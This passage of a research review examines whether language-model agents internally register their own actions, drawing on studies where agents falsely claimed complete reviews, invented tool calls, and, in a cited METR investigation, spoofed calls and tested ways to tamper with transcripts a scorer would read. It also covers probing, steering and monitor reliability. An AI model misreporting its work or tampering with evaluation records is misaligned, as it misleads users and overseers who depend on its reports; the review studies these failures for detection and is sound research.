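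Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The table gives the figures for the eight proprietary models, each run in its maker's own software.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these, falsely claimed to be complete | Of these, gap not mentioned |
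|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% |

OpenAI began rewarding honest admissions of failure before it released the GPT-5.6 models, yet together these models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rates probably don't carry over to everyday work, because the researchers made the tasks large and scattered after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

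Many of these claims describe actions the model never performed. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Within one session, the model reported real and invented actions of the same type in the same way. Smyth and colleagues also found that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the material as after reading nearly all of it. Taken alone, this finding makes it seem that the claim doesn't depend on the action at all.

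Other runs produced accurate reports. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke the number down by folder and named the unread proofs as the main gap in its review. The transcript shows that it had opened all 74. A model can therefore accurately report a long list of actions, which leaves the question of why it does so only in some runs.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183. The share may have risen because the parent agent sees its subagents' messages but not their file reads, so it has less evidence of what they left out.

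Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They checked 435 work reports against the tool records that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records support.

Yang and colleagues classified another 339 such claims, all of which the agent had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. For example, one agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after pushing the code to the wrong repository. In only 3.8% of the claims did the agent misstate which actions took place, when they happened or what they changed, and in another 6.2% it misstated the outcome of a check. Wholly invented actions may therefore be a small part of the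 problem in practice. However, this sample may under-represent them, because users complain about broken features but may not notice a skipped check for a long time.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, compares each claim with the preceding transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The transcript therefore usually contained evidence against a false report before the agent wrote it, but this doesn't show that the agent used that evidence.

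### Why each account fits these behaviours

Suppose that a model has some internal signal *S* for an action, equal to 1 for "done" and 0 for "not done", and that whether the action happened affects the report only through *S*. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the model claims the action when *S* = 1, and *r*₀ the chance when *S* = 0. The rate of false claims is then

P(*C* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*S* = 1 | *A* = 0) · *r*₁ + P(*S* = 0 | *A* = 0) · *r*₀.

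In Gurram's study, the judge found a fabricated result in 131 (69%) of Gemini-2.0-Flash's 190 runs without a tool. At least three explanations fit this rate. The signal might be wrong in 69% of these runs, with reports that always match it (*r*₁ = 1, *r*₀ = 0). The signal might always be right, with the model claiming the action anyway in 69% of runs (*r*₀ = 0.69). Or the signal might not affect the report, so that *r*₁ and *r*₀ are both 0.69. Sessions where the tool ran add a second equation but also a new unknown, P(*S* = 1 | *A* = 1). That leaves two equations for four unknowns, and more transcripts of the same kind would only measure the two rates more precisely.

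On the no-distinction account, all the false reports are likely continuations of the text. Answers to technical questions often mention a quick script, results often follow actions, and reviewers usually begin by stating that they read everything. The account also fits the differences between failure types, since a sentence about failure is likely after the word "error" and an answer is likely after "ok". Claude Opus 5's accurate list of 74 proofs is harder to explain this way, but the agent could have copied it from notes it made during the review.

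If each tool has its own signal, a model may report some actions more accurately than others. Its signal could be reliable for test runs, which training often rewards, but poor for whether it opened a particular file. The signal for a weather lookup might switch on as soon as the model writes the call, which would produce the reports that Gurram observed. None of these studies measured how one model's false claims vary across tools with the rest of the task held fixed. Even that comparison would be ambiguous, because a model with a single shared signal could have learned to exaggerate about some tools more than others.

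The shared account explains these results equally well. A general signal might correctly indicate "not done" while training pushes the model to report success, as OpenAI's explanation of o3 suggests. The status line could then work by letting the signal affect the text. But it could equally work by making the model recheck the tool result and work out the answer then, without any stored signal. The harness also executed a call in every item of that benchmark, so *A* never varied. The results therefore concern whether the model registers that a tool succeeded, not whether it registers having acted.

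Deliberate forgery seems to offer better evidence that models internally distinguish real actions from fake ones. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls, and some agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. An agent that plans to fake a call must somehow distinguish it from a real one, but it could do this in its written reasoning, with a sentence such as "I will make it look as if this ran". Testing whether the hidden states also carry the distinction requires measurements inside the model, such as probes trained on false reports.

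## The internal signal before a tool call: one per tool or one for all

The experiments most relevant to whether a model has a separate signal for each tool or one for all tools examine the moment before a call, when the model has read the request and is about to write. Nothing has run at that point, so they can't show whether a model registers what it has done. They do show how researchers can find each kind of signal, and how easily either kind can turn out to reflect only the next word the model will write.

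### A vector for each tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the researchers build a vector for each tool from two or three example requests, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for a weather tool. Each prompt lists the tools, gives a request and ends partway through a tool call, at the quotation mark before the tool's name. The researchers average the hidden state at that last token over the examples for tool *k* to get its vector **t**ₖ. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector most similar to the request's hidden state at the same position.

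To switch the model from tool *j* to tool *k*, the researchers add the difference between the two vectors, so that **h** becomes **h** + α(**t**ₖ − **t**ⱼ), with α = 0.7 in the main experiment. They make this edit once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes the rest of the call unaided. Fifteen tools give 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edit made the model write the full name of the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without the edit. In the three models they studied most closely, adding random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs, about as many as with no edit.

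Four of the tools have names that begin with `get`, and the edit could not turn a `get_weather` call into a `get_news` call in any of the eight models. An edit at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, and that token is `get` for both tools. The model then completes the name from the unedited prompt. In another run, the researchers replaced the names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14`, which also share their first token. In each of seven models, the edit then worked for at most 2 of 210 pairs, compared with 187 to 209 when the names were readable.

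These failures suggest that a tool vector may encode little more than the upcoming word. To test this, the researchers computed the direction in the hidden states that raises the score of the first token of a tool's name (the name direction). They steered with the name direction alone and, separately, with the tool-vector difference after removing its component along the name directions. All edits for a given pair and layer had the same length.

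| Model and layer | Pairs switched by the tool-vector difference | After removing the name directions | By the chosen tool's name direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle layer | 92 of 210 | 93 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle layer | 125 | 113 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 53 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 |

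At the last layer, the edit's effect comes entirely from the name direction. In the middle layers, the edit works nearly as well without that direction, so the tool vectors there carry information about the choice that later layers turn into a name. The researchers picked the middle layers where the two directions differed most, which could exaggerate the contrast, but the contrast held on other requests. The effect is also weaker in the middle layers, and on Llama only a quarter of the pairs switched. The concern that separate tool directions only reflect different words therefore applies mainly to late layers.

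The vectors might also reflect only what the request is about. A small text encoder that saw only the request, with no access to the language model's hidden states, identified the correct tool for 81% of requests. A question about the weather, for example, is easy to match with a weather tool. Such matching could also explain the results for base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the correct tool name for 3% of requests, yet the nearest tool vector was the correct one for 75%. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 10% and 82%. These gaps don't establish that base models already represent which tool to use but can't yet act on it, because their hidden states may contain only the topic of the request.

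The researchers ran a better test on conversations with an airline's booking system, where all the tools share one topic. They trained a linear probe on hidden states recorded just before the model wrote a tool's name. The probe covers only the tools that each model called at least ten times, which were five to nine of the system's 14. It identified the coming tool in 61% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the most frequent tool would have scored at most 27% to 57%. The researchers then replaced the tool names with arbitrary tags and made a second version in which every tool had a different tag. A probe trained on one version did equally well on the other. A probe that detected only the coming word would have failed, because the word for each tool had changed.

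This is the strongest evidence here for a tool-specific signal. It is only a correlation, from test sets of at most 59 calls, and the tools' descriptions remained when their names were removed.

### One vector for every tool

Every prompt in those experiments had already opened a call, so the model only had to choose a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied the earlier step, where the model either begins a call or answers in ordinary text. In the paper's main model, Qwen3-8B, every call begins with the same special token, so the first output token shows whether the model chose to make a call.

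They found that changing a single verb in a coding prompt could change this decision. A request to "write" a function led to a tool call, while an otherwise identical request to "discuss" it led to a text answer. They collected 500 such pairs, using several verbs of each kind, and kept only pairs in which the swap had this effect. They used 300 pairs to find the signal and 200 to test it.

Activation patching showed that the difference between the prompts is at the verb in early layers and has moved to the last token of the prompt by layer 24, about two thirds of the way through the network. Copying the last token's hidden state at that layer from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a call in all 200 test pairs. Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two prompts' hidden states over the 300 training pairs and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding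 it to "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

These clean results are partly due to how the pairs were selected, so the tests on other material matter more. The same direction worked on prompts about web search, database queries and email, which had different tools and verbs. With its length adjusted to each domain, it switched the decision both ways in all 300 test pairs, while a random vector of the same length switched none. Gong and colleagues also applied the original vector to long customer-support sessions for a telecom company, with 16 to 43 tools and earlier calls in the context. Adding it turned 70.0% of text responses into calls, and subtracting it removed 36.7% of calls. Random vectors changed 0.0% and 1.5%, respectively. In another test, the requests were only remarks such as "I haven't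 gotten to ... yet", with no instruction. Subtracting the vector removed 93.1% of the calls that these requests would otherwise have triggered.

Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure on six other models, deriving a new vector for each. On average, transfer to the three new domains succeeded in at least 87.7% of cases in every model except Granite-3.3-8B, where it succeeded in 43.0%.

However, transfer across tools is less surprising given that every call starts with the same token. A vector that only made this token more likely would transfer to every tool, so the objection about the coming word applies here too. Gong and colleagues found three attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism) in later layers that attend more to the instructions on how to format a call when the prompt says "write". When they added the vector to a "discuss" prompt, these heads supported the opening token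 almost as strongly as they do for "write", so at least part of the vector's effect comes through computation in later layers. A sharper test would remove the opening token's direction from the vector and steer with the rest, as the researchers did for tool names.

### A tendency to call, and a brake on it

Gong and colleagues measured how likely a tool call was when different parts of the prompt were removed. They found nearly the opposite of what one would expect if "write" switched on a signal to act.

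| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Call probability, neutral request | Call probability, request to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool descriptions | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The instructions on call format create a strong tendency to call tools, and the tool descriptions make that tendency depend on the request. Empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls, so the tendency only takes effect when there is a task. Verbs like "discuss" suppress it, while verbs like "write" have little effect on it.

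Gong and colleagues traced this suppression with transcoders, which are trained to approximate a network's feed-forward layers and split their output into many separate features. In the layers where the vector forms, features more active for "discuss" account for about twice as much of the difference as features more active for "write". Switching off the five most suppressive of 655,360 features raised the call rate on analysis prompts to 25.5%, so most of the suppression remained.

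A high score from a probe along the tool-call vector would therefore mainly mean that nothing has suppressed a tendency the prompt had already created. The score is useful for predicting a call, but it falls well short of showing that the model represents that it is running the tests, let alone that it has run them.

### Decisions before the visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether the decision to call a tool comes during this reasoning or before it. They ran Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, recorded whether each response ended in a tool call, and trained linear probes to predict this from hidden states at different points.

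Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUROC was lower at about 5% of the way through the reasoning and close to 1.0 at the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time.

A probe could predict whether the model will call a tool well before the model has decided. In both sets, some requests come with suitable tools and others don't, and in one set the cases that call for no tool are those where none of the tools fits. The probe could therefore be detecting how well the tools fit the request, which is already in the prompt.

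Steering gives more direct evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average state before a text answer from the average state before a tool call, and used the difference to push the model toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction of the push. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

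When steering led the model to make a call, its reasoning usually supported the call. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100, and made that call. Two other language models classified the responses by how the reasoning had changed, and agreed on 58 cases from the main set of requests in which Qwen3-4B had switched to a call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. In the other five, it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it.

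Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a decision the model has already made. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this order, because they applied the vector while the model was writing its reasoning as well as before. The vector may have changed the reasoning, which then led to the call. One comparison favours this explanation. At the strongest setting, steering towards a call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on the main set when it reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, we would not expect it to make the model easier to steer, though a longer response also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

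Under either reading, a model can write a fluent justification for an action that an outside edit caused, so its written reasoning about its actions is weak evidence of what its internal states contain.

### A needed call that never comes

Tool calling also offers an extreme case of a model failing to act on information a probe can read. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate requests that need a tool from requests that don't. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in three sizes of Qwen2.5, yet the models failed to make a call in over 80% of the cases that needed one.

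Wang and colleagues describe the probe as reading the model's intent and call such a model a "lazy agent". But the probe's labels record whether a request needs a tool, not what the model is about to do. Qwen2.5-1.5B called a tool on 11.5% of the test requests that needed one and on 14.6% of those that didn't. That difference is too small to mean much (the rates fit 11 and 14 out of 96), and the results give no sign that the model's calls depended on need. A more cautious description is that the hidden states distinguish the two kinds of request but this distinction doesn't control the call. Cheng and colleagues found a milder mismatch between hidden states and calls when the tool was a calculator.

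However, the direction for need does push the model towards calling a tool, whether or not the request needs one. Adding it at moderate strength raised the probability of the tokens that open a call by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by the same amount. At four times that strength, the model called a tool on 36.5% of the requests that needed one and 50.0% of those that didn't.

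Wang and colleagues propose combining the vector with the probe. Their method adds the vector when the probe is confident that a request needs a tool, subtracts it when the probe is confident that it doesn't, and otherwise leaves the model alone. The call rate rose to 35.4% on requests that needed a tool and fell to 5.2% on those that didn't. The improvement came from an outside intervention that linked the distinction between these requests to the decision to call, which suggests that the model itself had barely linked them.

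Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises at the first few tokens. A call counts only if the model writes an exact opening string, which competes with all the ordinary ways to begin an answer. The prompt strongly affects which opening the model writes. Without its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Qwen2.5-1.5B made no calls, much as Qwen3-8B hardly ever called a tool without the format instructions. A model can therefore need a tool, represent that need internally in a readable form, and still write "The answer is ..." because the prompt didn't make a call likely enough.

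### Which tool, and whether to call

The model first decides whether to open a tool call, then chooses the tool's name a few tokens later. The tool-call vector, which suggests a shared signal, concerns the first choice, and the tool vectors, which suggest separate signals, concern the second, so the two results don't conflict.

The way the researchers built the vectors also determined what they could find. Suppose again that the state combines a shared part **s** with a part **u**ₖ for tool *k*. The experiments on tool choice subtract one tool's vector from another's:

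(**s** + **u**ₖ) − (**s** + **u**ⱼ) = **u**ₖ − **u**ⱼ.

Whatever the tools have in common cancels out, so this method could not have detected a shared signal even if there was a strong one. Gong and colleagues compared a call with no call, so their coding vector contains **s** along with whatever is specific to coding. The vector also worked with email, which shows that **s** is large enough to matter but not that the coding part is zero. In the transfer tests, each new domain had only one tool to call, so the tests could not have revealed a pull towards coding tools. The telecom sessions offered many tools, but Gong and colleagues measured only whether a call began, not which tool the model chose. Adding the coding vector in a session with several tools and recording which one the model names would show whether the vector also favours particular tools.

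Wang and colleagues built separate vectors for coding, mathematics, search and translation, and a global vector from all the domains together. The overlap between vectors for different domains ranged from 0.03 to 0.42, on a scale where a vector's overlap with itself is 1. With the probe still deciding when to intervene, the global vector alone raised the rate of needed calls from 11.5% to 39.6%, while the domain vectors alone raised it only to 12.5%. Averaging over domains cancels much of what is specific to each, so we would roughly expect this result if a common direction drives the decision to call and the domain-specific parts mostly add noise. However, the test set is small, and all the vectors come from labels of whether a call was needed, not whether the model made one.

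A record of finished actions may not have the same structure, with a general mark for "done" and a further part for each tool. Before a call, the model has an obvious use for a shared signal, because it must write the same opening token whatever the tool. But reports such as "I ran the tests", "The email is on its way" and "Your flight is booked" share no special token, and a model could learn to write each of them correctly without a signal that covers all three.

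### About to act and having acted

None of these experiments can decide between the three accounts of what a model represents about its past actions. The accounts concern *A*, whether the execution log records the action. The experiments measure the signal before the model has written the call, so *A* is 0 in every example and they can't test whether the signal tracks it.

The signal before a call is also the same whether the harness then runs the call or drops it, because the text up to that point is identical. In Gurram's runs without a tool result, a monitor that relied on this signal would nearly always have predicted that the call would run.

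The tool-call vector concerns the model's next output, not the history of the session, so the signal may be gone by the time the model reports an action, even if the action took place. An agent that writes "I ran the tests and they passed" is answering in text whether or not it ran them, so a probe along the vector should read "no call" in both cases. For example, the telecom sessions contained earlier calls, but at many later points the model would have replied in text without the added vector.

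To link the signal before a call to the later report, a researcher would have to track it after the call. One way is to train a probe on activations just before calls, then apply it at the start of reports that all claim a test was run, some truly and some falsely. If the probe's scores separate the true reports from the false ones, the model may reuse part of the earlier signal as a record of the call. Even if not, the model may still have a record in another direction in its activations.

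The other way is to look for a causal connection. When the model writes its report, it can still attend to the hidden state from just before the call, and the report might depend on that state more than on the tool result. To test this, the researcher could replace the earlier state with one from a session in which the model was about to answer in text, leaving the written call and its result unchanged. If the model then stops reporting that it ran the tests, its report depended partly on having been about to run them. This could explain some fabricated actions. If the harness dropped a call, the model would have the same earlier state as if the call had gone through, and might report a completed run for that reason. Habit alone would produce the same false report, so only the intervention could separate the two explanations.

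Even a signal that persists from the call to the report might record only the request. Researchers can test this by keeping the call fixed and varying what follows it: a normal result, a notice that the harness refused to run the call, or nothing. A signal for having acted should be high after the result and low after the refusal. If the signal is equally high in all three cases, it shows only that the model made the call.

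## Whether a model keeps track of what has happened in a session

A user who reads "I ran the tests and they passed" will assume that the tests ran after the last edit. The transcript rarely states this, so the model has to infer it from the order of the calls and results. Several experiments have looked in hidden states for the results of this kind of inference, mostly with events simpler than test runs.

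### A login page with six states

An experiment from 2026 used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and invented agent sessions on a login page. The agent may always read, but it may write only after logging in. Three failed logins lock the account for good, and logging out resets the count of failures to zero. A session is always in one of six states:

```
zero failures --fail--> one failure --fail--> two failures --fail--> locked
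      |                      |                      |                   |
      +------- log in -------+------- log in -------+             login attempt
                             |                                          |
                             v                                          v
                         logged in                                 rule broken
                             |
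                             +--log out--> zero failures
```

Writing while logged out also breaks a rule, and a session that has broken one stays in that state forever.

The experimenters produced about 4,000 sessions containing tool calls, results and irrelevant material. The transcripts never give the current state, and the third failed login returns the same error as the first two. The model read these sessions but did not act in them. The experimenters recorded the model's hidden state after each event, trained a linear probe to predict the current state from it, and tested the probe on other sessions.

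The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common state. But a classifier given only the transcript's word counts reached 76.9%, so much of the probe's accuracy can be achieved without the language model.

The control for order tests whether the probe could succeed just by counting events. A failed login, a successful login and a logout, in that order, end in the state "zero failures", but the same events end in "one failure" if the failed login comes last. A method that ignores order can't tell these sessions apart. At positions where order matters, any such method can be right at most 60.4% of the time, and the word-count classifier scored 53%. The probe scored 80.8%, so the hidden states must carry information about order.

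They may carry less than the full state, though. A method that used only the most recent login or logout would also beat an order-blind method. The experiment does not control for this shortcut, and the probe did best on states that the shortcut would get right, scoring 96% for "logged in" and "zero failures".

Reassuringly, the same procedure scored much lower on an untrained network. However, when the experimenters gave the probe meaningless labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing, it still scored well in early layers, so it could memorise templates there. They therefore relied on layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

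### Two failures or three

The probe identified "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly confusing this state with "locked". It was correct in 50.8% of the cases where the order of events was needed to tell the two apart, which is about chance. No layer gave meaningfully better results. In a second set of sessions, with new wording and the rules stated at the start, the figure was 56%.

The probe's errors also changed as uneventful turns accumulated. Right after a failed login, it correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The experimenters describe this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked. But after a long run of uneventful turns, the probe's output was "locked" about nine times in ten whichever state was correct,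 so it depended mainly on the run itself. A locked session can continue only with uneventful turns unless it breaks a rule, so long runs may have been more common among the locked sessions in the training data.

When the probe's reading is wrong, the model may have miscounted, or it may keep no count and the probe may be guessing. To tell which, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared their readings in the cases the original probe had got wrong. If the model held a definite but mistaken count, both new probes should find it. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, which suggests that the original probe was guessing. It had made these errors with 79% to 93% confidence, so anyone relying on that confidence to monitor the model would have been badly misled.

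The experimenters conclude that the model doesn't store the count. This goes a little too far, since a linear probe can miss information stored in another form, but they found no sign of a count in the form that most monitoring research looks for. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes more generally that transformers can be unreliable even at tracking a finite set of states under fixed rules. An agent's claim that it ran the tests three times therefore deserves more suspicion than its claim that it ran them at all, at least if the agent is a small model, since larger ones may count better.

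### A running state, or an answer on demand

A probe that can read the state after every event suggests that the model keeps it up to date. Two larger studies give conflicting evidence on whether models do this.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models long sequences of two or three letters. A hidden Markov model produced each sequence. This is a random process with a few hidden states, which determine the chances of the next letter and the next state. The best possible predictor keeps a belief state **η**, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states given the letters so far, and updates it after each letter *x*:

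**η**_new = **η** *T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of **η** *T*ₓ).

The matrix *T*ₓ gives the chance of producing *x* and moving from one state to another. Across 40 such processes, a linear probe recovered **η** from the hidden states, explaining 83% to 99% of its variation at the best layer. The models also used **η** in their predictions, which became much worse when the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes **η** with the encoding of an unrelated belief. Putting in the correct belief left the predictions roughly as good as before.

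Tang and colleagues found no such running record in their stories about objects being put into seven boxes, moved between them or taken out. Each prompt ends with a phrase like "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, a probe on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in the named box with an accuracy near 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 0.3, where chance is 0.12. The researchers also couldn't read a box's updated contents at the sentences describing each change. The model seems to collect the relevant sentences once the prompt names a box.

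A difference between the tasks could explain this. Every letter in the random sequences depends on the hidden state, so the model needs its belief about that state at each step, while the contents of a box matter only if the model is asked about them. Another factor, Tang and colleagues suggest, is that their sentences name the objects, so the model can find them again later. By contrast, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports that models trained or fine-tuned to follow a series of swaps learn mechanisms for tracking the resulting order.

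In a coding session, an agent that has just changed a file must decide whether to test it, so whether the tests have run affects what it should write next. The same fact is of little use in the middle of a long edit. A probe might therefore find the fact at some points in the session and not at others. Even finding it at every point would not prove that the model carries the fact forward, because the model could work it out again from the context each time.

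Working out an answer on demand also leads to particular mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handles removal by tagging the removed object, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. The tag that affects the answer isn't tied to a box, so they predicted that the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0" would make the model omit a hat that had been in Box 3 all along. It did so in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B made the same error in 49%. Erasing the tag at the layer where this worked best restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

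By analogy, an agent that deletes `config.json` from one folder might later omit a file of the same name in another folder. A developer who saw only the final report would take this for carelessness or invention, although the model had tracked the deletion and mistakenly applied it to the second file too.

### How a model looks something up

The lookback mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe gives a more exact picture of an answer on demand. They studied short stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, the computation runs as follows:

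1. The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup forward to the word "coffee". These copies are the address. The coffee's own mark sits beside them.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. These copies are the pointer.
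4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the mark beside it, "second drink".
5. That mark serves as a new pointer, with which attention fetches the word "coffee".

The evidence for the last two steps is unusually good. The researchers wrote a second version of the story with different drinks, where the correct answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the hidden state of the last token from this version into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so it had already fetched the word by then. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied state must have encoded something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

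In the test-running example, the marks for the tool and the run would be the address, stored alongside "42 passed". If the user asks "Did you run it?" several edits later, the question supplies the pointer to that address, and the model can answer yes without having carried a marker through the edits.

Answering "no" is harder to explain. If the tests never ran, there is no matching address, but attention still has to distribute its weight over the tokens in the context. It might retrieve the agent's plan to run the tests, a call that the harness dropped, or test output that the user pasted in. Unless the model detects that the match is poor, it could answer "yes" based on the wrong event. This could be one way a model comes to claim an action it never performed, but that is a conjecture. The story experiments can't show how often look-up fails, because the researchers used only stories for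 which the model had answered correctly.

These experiments do show how patching could miss such a mechanism. Some of the stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Changing the hidden states at that sentence in layers 10 to 23 altered the model's answer, and so did changing them at the question and answer after layer 31. Between those two ranges, only making both changes together altered the answer. Prakash and colleagues think this is because the address and pointer no longer match when only one of them changes. A researcher who patched only the test result at such a layer could therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model's report doesn't depend on it.

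### An agent with a key

In all these experiments, the model read about events that others had caused. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* comes closer to the question about a model's own actions, because gpt-oss-20b chose its own moves. It had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key by stepping on it, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers recorded 200 episodes with 3,194 decisions. They trained probes to detect the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, and tested them on situations absent from the probes' training data.

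| What the probe reads | Before the model reasons | After it reasons, just before it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

At every step, the prompt shows the current grid and states whether the agent has the key, but it includes none of the earlier moves. The perfect score before reasoning in the first row therefore means that the probe can read a fact the model has just been told. The agent has the key only if it picked it up in an earlier move, but an agent that started with the key would get the same prompt.

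The drop after reasoning is more informative. The fact is still in the prompt, but the hidden states near the action represent it less clearly. The model may retrieve the fact from its original position only when needed, or long reasoning may displace it. Either way, a monitor that probes only the last few tokens before a report might miss a fact that was easy to read earlier.

To measure whether the agent acts on its beliefs, the researchers estimated the value *g* that it places on each situation, based on the moves it chooses. For a move *a*, the belief-action gap is

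*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(result of *a*′)] − E[*g*(result of *a*)],

where the average E runs over the situations that the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that no other move looked better given what the probes read. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the moves agreed better with the decoded beliefs even as those beliefs became vaguer. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked, and yet it had walked into that wall.

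Editing the written reasoning changed the model's choice of move much more often than editing the hidden states. Even when the model had put at least 95% probability on one move, appending a sentence that called its second choice correct made that second choice its first in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases across all levels of confidence. Steering the hidden states towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the whole state of the last twelve reasoning tokens worked in at most 20.8% of cases. These edits all targeted the choice of move, and the study did not test whether changing the "has key" signal would make the agent claim to have picked up the key.

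### Events and the one who caused them

Language models can represent a changing situation and use that representation, and the results on letter sequences make it hard to argue that they only produce likely phrases. It is less certain whether they use such a representation when they report on their tool use.

None of these probes had to identify who acted. In the login sessions, "logged in" describes the account, and it would be just as correct if the user had pasted in a log of a colleague's session. The lookback stories do include the actor, and because the address combines a character with an object, the mechanism could distinguish "Bob ran the tests" from "Carla ran the tests". But Bob and Carla are both characters in a story. To answer "Did *you* run it?", the model has to connect "you" with the calls in its own earlier turns, which no story in that experiment required.

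The studies also can't tell us whether a model uses one signal across tools or a different signal for each. Nobody tried the login probe on a second system, such as a booking site where a reservation can be open, paid or cancelled. Even if the probe worked there, that would only show that the signal tracks the state of the outside system. Researchers would have to compare the model's own actions with events that the user pasted in to learn whether the signal also marks the model's part in them.

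## Whether a model recognises an output as its own

A transcript labels the model's earlier turns as its own, but the label is weak evidence that the model wrote them, because many interfaces let a developer insert text, called a prefill, into those turns. A model that can tell a prefill from its own output must be relying on something other than the label.

### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models recognise a single word as their own output. He showed the model a sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

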